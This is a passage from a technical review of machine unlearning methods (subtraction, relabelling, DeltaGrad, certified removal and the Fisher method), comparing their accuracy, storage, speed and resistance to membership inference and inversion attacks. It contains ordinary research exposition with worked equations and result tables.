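In a test of deleting one class from CIFAR-100, subtraction immediately left the network unable to recognise the class, while relabelling took about five epochs to do the same. With continued training instead, the network still classified about 40% of the deleted class correctly after 10 epochs. This is a failure to forget, because a network that had never seen the class would have no reason to predict it. Subtraction undid the updates from about 6% of the batches and also lowered accuracy on the other classes, but a little fine-tuning restored that accuracy.

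For the membership inference attack, Graves and colleagues trained 16 shadow models on CIFAR-100. Shadow models are stand-ins for the target model, and the attacker knows what data they were trained on. The researchers used the shadow models' predictions to train one attack network per class to tell training records from others. They trained each shadow model and the target model for 10 epochs, then deleted a set of individual records and measured the attack's recall on them.

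| Epochs of further training | Continued training | Relabelling | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Graves and colleagues aimed the inversion attack at the digit 3 in MNIST, and for each model they picked the images that looked most like a 3. After 10 epochs of continued training, the digit was still somewhat recognisable. Relabelling made the images useless almost at once. Subtraction worked less well, leaving dark, jumbled images that still seemed to hint at the digit's general shape. It took about five epochs of fine-tuning to make them almost unrecognisable. They conclude that subtraction is better suited to removing a few records than to removing a class.

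They also measured overall accuracy as they undid more and more batches, averaging over 10 runs. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they undid 1% of the batches or fewer. Beyond that it fell quickly, but fine-tuning could restore it.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Because the baseline is continued training, the results do not show whether subtraction produces anything like a retrained model. Even the baseline reached a recall of zero on the membership test after three epochs, so it would have passed on that test alone. The evidence against the baseline comes from the inversion images and its accuracy on the deleted class.

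Graves and colleagues also report the attack's recall but not its false positive rate. If the attack wrongly flags some photographs from outside the training set, a recall of zero on the deleted photographs would distinguish them from those the model never trained on.

The zero may also result from damage to the network. The attack networks were trained on the predictions of intact shadow models. If subtraction makes the target's predictions uncertain for every record, the attack may also fail to identify the retained records as members.

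The unrounded recall figures match 116, 11 and 7 records out of 119, so the test probably deleted 119 records or a multiple of that. In random batches of 64, deleting 119 of the 50,000 training images would affect about 14% of batches, well above the level at which accuracy falls, so the network was probably inaccurate when recall first reached zero. The zeros after fine-tuning are better evidence of forgetting, because accuracy has recovered by then. From the third epoch, though, continued training does equally well.

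### How quickly deletions reach the 1% limit

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 fill 782 batches of 64. If the operator fills the batches at random, r deletions affect on average this share of them:

share of batches affected = 1 − (1 − 1/782)^r

Eight deletions affect about 1% of the batches, 100 affect about 12%, and 1,000 affect about 72%. An operator who receives one request a week would reach the limit in two months, after deleting only 0.016% of the records. Batches of 32 would allow about 16 deletions but double the number of updates to store.

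A whole class is far beyond the limit. About a tenth of MNIST images are 3s, so 99.9% of random batches of 64 contain at least one. Graves and colleagues got around this in the MNIST accuracy test by limiting the deleted class to 100 training images, as they explain in the published version of their paper. The same cap could account for the 6% of batches affected on CIFAR-100, since 100 images would affect about that share of random batches of 32, while all 500 training images of a class would affect about 27%. The accuracy test on MNIST, and perhaps the one on CIFAR-100, therefore removed far fewer images than a full class contains.

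### Storage, and grouping records likely to be deleted

Each stored update is as large as the model. ResNet-18 has just over 11 million parameters, so at 4 bytes each, an update takes about 45 MB. Ten epochs of 782 batches each produce 7,820 updates, or about 350 GB. DeltaGrad would need twice as much for the same run. Graves and colleagues argue that this much storage usually costs less than retraining, and they suggest relabelling to operators who cannot afford it.

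Keeping the same batches in every epoch saves space, because each batch then needs only one stored total. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the method this way. For ResNet-18, 782 totals would take about 35 GB, however many epochs the training lasted.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the records that people are most likely to delete into the same batches. One hundred such records would fit into two batches, so deleting all of them would affect about 0.3% of the batches instead of 12%. Graves and colleagues note that an operator who expects requests for only some of the data can store only the updates that involve those data. The totals for two batches would take 90 MB.

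This works only if the operator guesses correctly who will ask for deletion. If the operator has stored only those two totals and someone else asks, there is no stored update to subtract. The people in the grouped batches may also differ from everyone else. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to want their data removed. When one person in a batch asks for deletion, the operator undoes the contribution of everyone in it, including similar people who did not ask.

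### Independent tests of subtraction

Becker and Liebig trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images, in batches of 32 for 50 epochs, and repeated the experiment with 20 random starting points. They subtracted the stored updates without fine-tuning. Deleting a single image reduced average accuracy on the retained images from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on test images from 87% to 53%. Deleting ten images reduced accuracy on the retained images to 19%. Networks retrained from scratch had 100% accuracy on the retained images in both cases.

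Much of this is due to the small dataset. It fills only 32 batches, so one image affects about 3% of them and ten images affect about 27%. The results are consistent with the 1% limit and show how severe the damage can be beyond it.

Becker and Liebig also ran a membership inference attack. The more images they deleted, the lower the membership probability the attack assigned to them. But the network was returning to its untrained state, so this drop doesn't show that it forgot only those images. If every batch contains a deleted record, subtracting all the updates restores the random starting parameters, which contain no information about the deleted data or any other training data.

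Becker and Liebig compared the attack with a score based on the Fisher information. To compute it, they sum the squared gradients of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the deleted records' correct labels, then take the reciprocal. Large gradients mean that the parameters no longer fit those records closely, so the score should fall as a model forgets. For retrained networks, the score and the attack's success both fell as the deletions grew. With amnesiac unlearning, larger deletions made the attack less successful but raised the score. Becker and Liebig conclude that a failed attack is necessary but not sufficient evidence of forgetting, and that different unlearning methods may need different measures.

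Zhang and colleagues obtained much better results. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three datasets: Adult (48,842 census records), Bank (45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaigns) and COMPAS (7,215 records of criminal defendants). To test whether unlearning affects fairness, they compared predictions across groups defined by sex, race or age.

When half of one group's records were deleted, amnesiac unlearning stayed close to retraining on every fairness measure, and accuracy and related scores changed by less than 5%. When 1% to 20% of all records were deleted at random, amnesiac unlearning seemed prone to a loss of fairness, although the pattern was not consistent across datasets, and retraining was more accurate on the Adult and Bank datasets.

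Subtraction alone is unlikely to explain such small changes in accuracy. If 1% of the records are deleted at random, 47% of batches of 64 contain at least one of them, and if 20% are deleted, nearly all batches do. Fine-tuning, or grouping the deleted records into the same batches, probably accounts for much of the preserved accuracy. Accuracy is also weak evidence on Bank, because by Zhang and colleagues' count only 963 of its records belong to the rarer class. A model that always predicted the other class would be right about 98% of the time.

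### Subtracting only part of each update

In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) try to avoid the damage by subtracting less. Before storing an update, the operator sets many of its entries to zero. The share of zeros is highest in the early layers, which learn general features such as simple shapes, and lower in the later layers, which learn to tell the classes apart. The smaller updates also take less space to store.

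They deleted one class from each of several datasets and measured accuracy on the remaining classes, without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the deleted class was zero in every test.

| Dataset and network | Retrained | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet9 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 73.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet18 | 92.2% | 17.2% | 89.6% |
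| OrganAMNIST (body scans), ResNet50 | 92.8% | 18.0% | 89.9% |

After full subtraction, the CIFAR-10 network was barely better than guessing. The damage can also be very uneven. Gogineni and Nadimi (2024) published an earlier version of the work under the same title. In that version, deleting the 3s from a small MNIST network left it unable to recognise any 7s, though it still classified 99.7% of the 9s correctly. Average accuracy on the retained digits was 52%, which does not show that one digit was lost completely. With partial subtraction, the network recognised 84% of the 7s.

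Partial subtraction preserves accuracy well, but it is less clear how much the model forgets. Gogineni and Nadimi judge forgetting by accuracy on the deleted class and do not attack the models, so the variant has not passed the kind of test that Graves and colleagues proposed. Partial subtraction also leaves most of the deleted data's influence on the early layers. Similarly, Becker and Liebig warn that resetting only the final, classifying part of a network would ruin its accuracy and still leave information about the training data in the earlier layers.

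### Independent tests of relabelling

Relabelling does less damage to accuracy on the retained data. In the 2024 tests by Gogineni and Nadimi, deleting the 3s from MNIST left accuracy on the other digits between 87% and 97%, depending on the network. Accuracy on some individual digits was lower, and one network recognised only 52% of the 9s. Gogineni and Nadimi trained the networks on the relabelled images alone, whereas Graves and colleagues also include the retained data, which should protect the other classes better. Updating only some of the parameters in each layer raised accuracy on the retained digits by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

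Foster and colleagues compared relabelling with retraining from scratch, a comparison missing from the 2020 experiments. They used ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, a newer kind of image-recognition network. A higher attack score in the table means that the membership inference attack more often classified the deleted images as training data.

| Deleted data and network | Accuracy on deleted data, retrained | Accuracy on deleted data, relabelled | Attack score, retrained | Attack score, relabelled |
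|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images, ResNet18 | 94% | 59% | 74% | 25% |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images, Vision Transformer | 99% | 73% | 92% | 10% |
| Pictures of the sea, ResNet18 | 91% | 47% | 52% | 4% |
| Pictures of rockets, ResNet18 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% |

For the 100 random images, the attack score was 76% on the original ResNet18 and 74% on the retrained network, so it gave little indication of whether a network had trained on them. Relabelling, which trains the network on wrong labels, lowered the score to 25%. An attacker who looked for unusually low scores could then pick out many of the deleted images more easily than before. Foster and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide information can draw attention to it.

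The same happened with the sea pictures, which the networks had learned as part of a broader category. A retrained network still places most of them in that category, but the relabelled network gets more than half of them wrong.

Relabelling erred in the opposite direction when the deleted data was an entire CIFAR-100 class. For the rocket class, the attack score was 30% after relabelling, compared with 1% after retraining. For the mushroom class, the scores were 46% and 0.2%. Accuracy on the deleted data was zero for both classes after both relabelling and retraining, so the remaining leak could not be detected from accuracy.

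## Certified removal from convex models

A membership inference attack revealed a leak in the relabelled networks that was not apparent from their accuracy, but testing with one attack may miss leaks that another would reveal. Guo and colleagues therefore prove a limit on what anyone can learn about a deleted record from the released model, whatever attack and however much computing power they use.

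### The definition

Certified removal compares two procedures: training on all the data and then removing a record, and training from scratch without that record. Training has to involve some randomness, because otherwise each procedure would give the same model every time and there would be no probabilities to compare.

Let T be any set of possible models. A removal method is ε-certified if this holds for every T, every dataset and every record:

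e^(−ε) ≤ P(removal gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

When ε is 0, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given model. Retraining from scratch meets this standard but saves no time. When ε is 1, one procedure can be up to 2.7 times as likely as the other to produce a given model.

Some kinds of noise cannot keep the ratio within limits for very unlikely models. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, allows for this:

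P(removal gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in T) + δ

The same must hold with removal and retraining swapped. δ is roughly the probability that the limit on the ratio fails. Guo and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments.

### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker sees a released model and wants to know whether the operator removed a certain record from it or never had that record. Any way of deciding amounts to a list of models for which the attacker answers "removed". If T is that list, the probability that removal gives a model in T is the attack's true positive rate, or recall. The probability that retraining gives a model in T is its false positive rate. The definition then says:

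true positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ

With an ε of 1, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can therefore identify at most about 2.7% of the removed records, plus δ. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives the same limit for differential privacy. Applying the definition to the models that are not on the attacker's list gives a second limit, which is stricter when false positives are common. This table shows the lower of the two limits, without δ.

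| False positive rate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 55% | 82% | 98% | 99.7% |

An ε of 1 tightly limits how often an attacker can confidently identify a removed record, but it limits ordinary guesses less. If half the models had the record removed and half never saw it, an attacker could tell which kind a model was up to 73% of the time. At an ε of 5, the certificate guarantees almost nothing. These are upper bounds, and real attacks may be much less accurate.

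*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that a condition of this form is equivalent to limits on the errors of every possible test. If a removal method fails the definition for some ε and δ, some test exceeds the corresponding ceiling, even if nobody has found it yet. This is the best argument for Guo and colleagues' view, because an operator who wants to keep every attack on the released model within these limits has to meet the definition.

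The guarantee applies to someone who sees only the model after removal, not to someone who also kept the earlier version. Guo and colleagues say that a less strict notion of removal may satisfy the data's owner in practice.

### Differential privacy

Certified removal borrows its form from differential privacy, which compares training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(training on D gives a model in T) / P(training on D′ gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

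Differential privacy is sufficient for certified removal. If a training procedure is differentially private, the operator can leave the model unchanged after a deletion request, because it is already almost indistinguishable from one trained without the record.

Certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training records and labels a new case by looking up the most similar one. It is not differentially private, because it exposes the records it stores, but deleting a record gives exactly the classifier that the operator would have built without it. Unlike differential privacy, which protects everyone from the start, certified removal protects people only after they ask for deletion.

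Guo and colleagues note that this wider protection considerably reduces the accuracy of most differentially private models, even when ε is large. They place certified removal between the extremes of retraining, which keeps full accuracy but makes every deletion slow, and differential privacy, which requires no computation at deletion but reduces accuracy.

### Why nearby parameters are not enough

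Guo and colleagues object to judging removal by distance, using a regression in which each record has its own weight. Record 1 has the input (1, 0, 0) and the target 1, record 2 has (0, 1, 0) and 2, and record 3 has (0, 0, 1) and 3. Training starts from zero weights, and only record 3 can change the third weight. Without a penalty on large weights, training on all three records gives the weights (1, 2, 3), and retraining without record 3 gives (1, 2, 0).

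Suppose an approximate removal gives the weights (1, 2, 0.003). They are only 0.003 away from the retrained model's weights, and the predictions are almost the same. But the nonzero third weight proves that record 3 was in the training data, and an attacker who knows that the removal method leaves a thousandth of the original weight can also work out the record's target, 3.

The example shows that closeness alone is not enough, but Wu and colleagues offer an optional noise step for DeltaGrad that hides the remaining distance. They aim for a guarantee of the same form as ε-certified removal. In the four-number example, suppose the operator knows that removal will end within 0.01 of the retrained value, 2. If the operator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01 to the result, and would have done the same to a retrained model, the outcome satisfies the definition with an ε of 1. An observer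 who sees 2.013 cannot be sure whether the noise was added to 2.01 or to 2.

Closeness can therefore lead to a certificate if the operator can prove how close the model is. Measuring the distance in a few experiments is not enough, because the definition covers every record. Wu and colleagues also object that certified removal requires non-standard, randomised training, whereas DeltaGrad adds noise afterwards.

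### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The operator minimises this sum over n records:

L(w) = (sum of the records' losses at w) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the parameter vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, w*.

At w*, the gradients of all the records and their shares of the penalty add up to zero. Let Δ be the part that belongs to the record the operator wants to remove, including its share of the penalty. Without that record, the gradient at w* is −Δ. A Newton step treats the retained-data loss as if it had the same curvature everywhere and jumps to where its minimum would then be:

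w after removal = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian of the retained-data loss at w*. The step H⁻¹Δ is also called the record's influence function, which statisticians have long used to estimate how much a record affects a fitted model.

In the four-number example, w* is 4, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 at that point is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The three retained numbers each contribute a curvature of 2, so H is 6. The step is −12/6 = −2, which takes w from 4 to exactly 2, the retrained value.

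The same is true of any least-squares regression, because squared error has constant curvature. Guo and colleagues conclude that removal from such models achieves an ε of 0 without noise. Their result assumes that training reached the exact minimum. If the operator had stopped at w = 3, the gradient of the loss on the 10 would be −14, so the formula would give a step of −2.33 and take w to 0.67, further from 2 than before.

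Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, measured the effect of stopping training early. They trained a least-squares model with a penalty to estimate the distance to objects in photographs. After 1,000 training iterations, the best ε that the Newton method could certify was about 4,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The Newton method became competitive with their own method only after about 5,000 iterations. An operator who has stopped early can instead compute the gradient of the retained data directly, which takes one pass through the data. At w = 3 that gradient is 6, so the step is −6/6 = −1 and w becomes 2.

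The Hessian requires the most computation. With d parameters it has d² entries, and building it from n records takes work proportional to d²n, but the operator can do most of this before any removal request arrives. Inverting it at removal time takes work proportional to d³, regardless of n.

### Bounding the gradient residual

The curvature of the logistic regression loss changes with w, so a Newton step will miss the minimum slightly. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient residual, which is the gradient of the retained-data loss at the new parameters. The residual is zero only at the retrained minimum. Unlike the distance to the retrained parameters, it can be computed without knowing where that minimum is.

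Let s stand for the step H⁻¹Δ. The gradient starts at −Δ and changes by the average Hessian along the step multiplied by s. Since Hs = Δ, this leaves:

residual = (average Hessian along the step − H) · s

The error therefore comes entirely from the change in curvature during the step. Guo and colleagues assume that each input has length at most 1, each record's loss gradient has length at most C, and the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most γ. The worst-case error then follows from three facts.

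- The penalty alone supplies a curvature of λ(n − 1), and Δ is no longer than 2C, so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)).
- Along the step, each of the n − 1 retained records changes the Hessian by at most γ‖s‖, which adds up to γ(n − 1)‖s‖.
- Multiplying this change by the length of the step gives γ(n − 1)‖s‖².

Substituting the longest possible step gives the bound:

length of the residual ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

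Doubling the number of records halves the bound on the residual, and doubling λ cuts it to a quarter. The distance from the retrained parameters is at most the residual divided by λ(n − 1), so the bound on that distance shrinks as 1/n². DeltaGrad's long-run bound also falls roughly with the square of the deleted share. By this measure the two methods have similar accuracy, although DeltaGrad replays the whole training run and the Newton method takes one step. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that in high dimensions one Newton step can be too few even to remove a single record.

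### Hiding the residual with a random term in the loss

A small residual can still give a record away, because its direction depends on the record. Guo and colleagues hide it with loss perturbation, an existing technique from differential privacy. Before training, the operator draws a random vector b and adds a linear term to the loss:

L_b(w) = L(w) + b · w

The operator draws each entry of b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and keeps b secret. The extra term tilts the loss in a random direction, which shifts its exact minimum slightly.

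The four numbers show why this works. Suppose a removal method ends at w = 2.01 instead of 2. The gradient of the three retained losses is then 0.06, which would reveal the influence of the 10 if there were no random term. With the random term, retraining sets 6w − 12 + b to zero, so it also ends at 2.01 when b is −0.06. If σ is 1, such a b is quite ordinary, because the random term typically moves the retrained value by about 0.17 in either direction.

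In general, a model with residual u under the noise b is the exact retrained model for the noise b − u. An observer who does not know b can only compare how likely the two noise vectors are. If u is short compared with σ, they are almost equally likely except in the far tails of the normal distribution, which is why the guarantee needs δ. Guo and colleagues also describe a noise distribution that needs no δ, with a density that falls off exponentially with the length of b.

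The proof is weak where it treats the residual as independent of b, because the residual depends on the trained parameters, which depend on b. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) finds that earlier proofs about loss perturbation in differential privacy mishandled the same kind of dependence. Guo and colleagues require the bound on the residual to be independent of b, but they do not work out how the residual's own dependence on b affects the probabilities.

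### The removal budget

With normally distributed noise, the certificate holds as long as the length of the residual stays below this budget:

removal budget = σε / c, where c = √(2 · ln(1.5/δ))

Each removal adds a residual, and in the worst case all the residuals point in the same direction, so the operator keeps a running total of their bounds. When the total would exceed the budget, the operator retrains on the remaining data with a new b and resets the total to zero.

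For a logistic regression with inputs no longer than 1, C is 1 and Guo and colleagues use a γ of 1/4. Suppose the operator has 10,001 records and chooses a λ of 0.01, a σ of 10, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.0001. Then:

cost of one removal = 4 × 0.25 × 1² / (0.01² × 10,000) = 1

removal budget = 10 × 1 / √(2 · ln 15,000) = 10 / 4.39 ≈ 2.28

Two removals bring the total to about 2. A third would bring it to about 3, so the operator has to retrain. A σ of 100 would allow 22 removals and a λ of 0.1 would allow about 228, but either change could lower accuracy. The chosen γ is also larger than necessary. The second derivative of the logistic loss never changes faster than about 0.096, and setting γ to that value would postpone retraining until the sixth removal.

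Removing several records in one step saves computation but uses up the budget faster. The step for m records can be m times as long, and the error grows with the square of the step's length. In the example, removing two records together would add about 4 to the error and force immediate retraining, whereas removing them one after the other adds 2.

### Measuring the cost of each removal

A budget that covers two deletions is of little use. Guo and colleagues get much further by calculating a bound for the actual record:

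length of the residual ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

X is the table of retained inputs, with one row per record, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. The operator has already computed the step s, so the rest takes little computation.

This bound is lower than the worst case for three reasons. The worst case assumes that the deleted record has the largest possible gradient, but a record that the model classifies confidently and correctly has a small one. The worst case also counts only the curvature from the penalty, although the retained data usually adds more. It also assumes that every retained input points along the step, while in real data many inputs are nearly perpendicular to it and barely affect ‖Xs‖.

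A shorter step uses much less of the budget because the calculation squares the step's length. In the example above, the longest possible step is 0.02. If the actual step were 0.001, the removal would count for at most 0.25 × 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.0025 against the budget, even if every input pointed along the step. The same budget would then cover 912 such removals instead of two.

On MNIST, the worst-case bounds on the residual were several orders of magnitude higher than the calculated bounds, which therefore allowed several orders of magnitude more removals. The true residual was much smaller still, and Guo and colleagues say a tighter analysis could therefore allow even more removals with the same noise.

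### The 2020 experiments

The MNIST experiment trains a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 8s. For a fixed number of removals, a looser ε requires less noise, which improves accuracy. A stronger penalty allows more removals, but a very strong one reduces accuracy.

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) gives exact figures for the same method on the same two digits. It reports the accuracy before any deletions and how many ordinary records the operator could remove before having to retrain.

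| σ | λ | Accuracy | Removals before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 |

With a λ of 0.01, raising σ from 1 to 10 allowed almost nine times as many removals and did not change accuracy. The accuracy lost at that setting therefore comes from the strong penalty, not the noise. With a λ of 0.0001, the penalty is too weak to constrain the parameters, and the same increase in noise lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

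For harder tasks, Guo and colleagues used large networks to turn each photograph or sentence into a list of numbers, called features, and trained only a linear model on these features. For LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene, they used a million images and took the features from a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures. With an ε of 1, supporting more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. On SST, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative, the ordinary model was 89.0% accurate, and a small loss of accuracy again allowed a large number of removals.

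| Dataset | Time for one removal | Time to retrain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 0.04 s | 15.6 s | 390 |
| LSUN | 0.48 s | 124 s | over 250 |
| SST | 0.07 s | 61.5 s | about 870 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours | about 20,000 |

These speed-ups are far larger than DeltaGrad's, but most of the retraining times are short. Retraining the LSUN model after each of 10,000 requests would take about two weeks, compared with 80 minutes for 10,000 Newton steps. An operator who can wait a few weeks to act on requests could instead collect them and retrain once, in about two minutes, with no loss of accuracy. The Newton method is more useful when each deletion has to take effect immediately or when retraining is slow.

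The LSUN and SST certificates cover only the linear model, and they assume that nobody will ask for a deletion from the data used to train the features. That is a large assumption when the data include a billion Instagram pictures. If someone who posted some of them asked for deletion, the Newton step would not remove that person's influence. The proof cannot extend to the feature network because its loss is not convex. The survey *SoK* (2026), which traces certified unlearning back to Guo and colleagues, also cites non-convexity as the reason convex certificates scale poorly to deep networks.

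### Features trained on private data

Guo and colleagues train the feature network with differential privacy when its training data also comes from people who may ask for deletion. The whole system's ε is then the network's ε plus that of the Newton removal.

"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" tests the method on SVHN with enough budget for ten removals. The baseline is a network trained entirely with differential privacy, which needs no update when someone asks for deletion. To cover ten deletions with a total ε of 0.1, this network must limit each record's effect to an ε of 0.01, which requires a lot of noise. Its accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits. Linear classifiers with certified removal, trained on features from an equally private network, reached 71.2%. The last layer needs much less noise than the network below it, so it can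 partly correct for the noisy features.

This is a large improvement at a very strict ε, but the Newton step still changes only the last layer. The deleted records keep whatever influence they had on the feature network, and differential privacy limits how much that influence can reveal. Wu and colleagues' objection that the GDPR requires more than differential privacy applies here too. An operator who accepts certified removal as a definition of deletion would answer that undetectable influence does no harm to privacy.

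### Why outliers use up the most budget

The share of the budget that a removal uses depends mainly on the length of the Newton step, which measures how much the record shaped the model. In the four-number example, removing the 10 takes a step of 2, while removing the 3 takes a step of 1/3. Neither removal leaves a residual, because the loss is squared error. In a logistic regression, where the bound grows roughly with the square of the step, a step six times as long would use about 36 times as much of the budget.

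Guo and colleagues sorted the MNIST training images by the length of their removal steps. The ten longest steps belonged to oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten shortest to typical-looking digits. A model fits an odd image poorly, so the image has a large gradient, and few other images pull the parameters in the same direction. When the operator removes a typical 3, the parameters barely change because thousands of similar images remain.

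In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) have since proved that if the model after removal still predicts the removed data well, finding that model is an easy optimisation problem. Their method also uses the Hessian, and they prove that it has an advantage over methods that use only gradients, including on logistic regression.

The number of removals in an experiment is therefore an average over the records that happened to be chosen. If the people who ask for deletion are unusual, the budget will run out sooner. Marchant and colleagues show that someone can also cause this deliberately by contributing records designed to use up more of the budget when they are removed. In their tests on 3s and 8s, retraining came much sooner, and at some settings the first such deletion triggered it. The certificate still holds, but the operator loses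 the time that certified removal was supposed to save.

### Paying for deletion in advance

The operator has to choose the noise and the penalty before training, so users would get a less accurate model from the first day, even if nobody ever requested deletion. On LSUN, the error rate rose from 11.4% to 16.7%. DeltaGrad and amnesiac unlearning do not reduce the original model's accuracy, but both require the operator to store a log of the training run.

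The operator also has to guess how many removal requests will come. Budgeting for 10,000 when only ten people ask lowers accuracy unnecessarily, and budgeting for too few leads to frequent retraining.

Benarroch and colleagues add noise only when a removal request arrives, rather than in advance. During training without noise, the operator keeps one number for each record that tracks how strongly it has influenced the parameters. To remove a record, the operator runs a few more training steps on the retained data and adds just enough noise to hide that record's influence. Because training without noise always gives the same model on the same data, Benarroch and colleagues use a slightly different definition of certified removal. They compare the released model with the one the same noisy steps would have produced if the record had never been in the training data.

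Fitting the noise to the record also means that removing a typical record no longer requires as much noise as removing an outlier. In the experiment on distances in photographs, a single noise level strong enough for every record was typically 11 times higher than the level a given record needed, and at least twice as high for 98.9% of the records. That experiment did add a little noise during training. Each certificate covers a single request to remove one record or a group, and does not directly cover a sequence of requests.

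## DeltaGrad and certified removal tested on the same linear models

Wu and colleagues found DeltaGrad up to 6.5 times as fast as retraining, while Guo and colleagues reported speed-ups of hundreds and thousands of times for their Newton step. These figures are hard to compare because the two groups used different data and trained their models differently. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2022), in *Certifiable Unlearning Pipelines for Logistic Regression*, ran both methods and a third, called Fisher, on the same six datasets. An earlier version of the study, *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021), includes some results that the later one leaves out.

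Every model in the study is a logistic regression. HIGGS has 28 features per record, covtype has 54 and MNIST has 784. The study uses MNIST twice, once with all ten digits and once with only 3s and 8s. Epsilon, from a 2008 machine-learning competition, has 2,000 features, and the cat and ship photographs from CIFAR-10 have 3,072. The study calls Guo and colleagues' Newton method "Influence", after the influence function.

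### The Fisher method and the added noise

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed the Fisher method in 2020. Like Influence, it takes a Newton step, but it computes the gradient on the retained data instead of the deleted data, and then adds noise:

w after removal = w − F⁻¹ · (gradient of the retained-data loss at w) + σ · F^(−1/4) · b

F is the Fisher matrix, which for logistic regression equals the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. The entries of the vector b are independent standard normal draws, and σ sets the amount of noise.

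Without the noise, this is the Newton step from the four-number example, where it reaches the retrained value even when training has stopped early. The step requires a pass through all the retained data.

The factor F^(−1/4) puts more noise where the loss is flat. A direction with curvature 0.0001 gets five times as much noise as one with curvature 0.0625. Noise in a flat direction does less harm because moving the parameters that way barely changes how well the model fits the data.

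Influence uses Guo and colleagues' random term in the loss. For DeltaGrad, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis add noise σ · b, equally strong in every direction, to the finished parameters after both the original training and the replay. They describe it as a Gaussian version of an earlier mechanism by Wu and colleagues.

### The three measures

The study measures the difference between two accuracies a and b like this:

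difference = |b − a| / (a + b) × 100%

Dividing the difference between two accuracies by their sum gives about half the usual percentage change. If a retrained model is right 90% of the time and the updated one 81%, accuracy has fallen by a tenth, but the formula gives 5.3%.

The study uses this formula for two of its three measures. Accuracy loss compares the updated model's test accuracy with that of a model retrained without noise. Accuracy disparity compares the updated model's accuracy on the deleted data with that of a model retrained with the same noise setting. A small disparity is meant to show that the updated model retains no more information about the deleted data than a retrained model would. The third measure is the speed-up over retraining.

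Each method also has a setting that trades accuracy for speed. For DeltaGrad it is T₀, the number of iterations from one exact gradient to the next, which the study sets to 2, 5, 50 or 100. Influence and Fisher can remove the deleted records in one step or in two, four or eight groups. Smaller groups make each Newton step shorter and more accurate, but every group needs a new Hessian.

### Random and targeted deletions

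Before testing the methods, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis measured how deletions affect a model retrained from scratch. Test accuracy hardly changed when they deleted almost half the records at random, and it fell only after they deleted more than 90%. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* attributes this to redundancy, since a few records from each class are enough to separate the classes about as well as possible.

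Targeted deletions, which all come from one class, reduce accuracy much more. In the harshest version, the researchers delete the records with the largest inputs first, a way of picking outliers that takes little compute. Deleting 15% of covtype this way lowered a retrained model's test accuracy by 10%. The same drop took 20% of the cat and ship data, but only 7.5% of MNIST, because all 4,500 deleted images were zeros, about three-quarters of the zeros in the training set.

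Mahadevan and Mathioudakis do not expect such an attack in practice, but they recommend evaluating methods on targeted deletions because random ones are a weak test. Their main comparison uses the deletion sizes that cause this 10% fall.

### Speed

The table gives speed-ups with σ set to 1 and all the records removed in one step.

| Dataset | Features | Training epochs | Influence | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
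| Covtype | 54 | 200 | about 200 | about 200 |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 784 | 1,000 | 168 | 9 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 20 | about 50 | about 50 |
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 200 | 29 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and ships | 3,072 | 500 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Epsilon | 2,000 | 60 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

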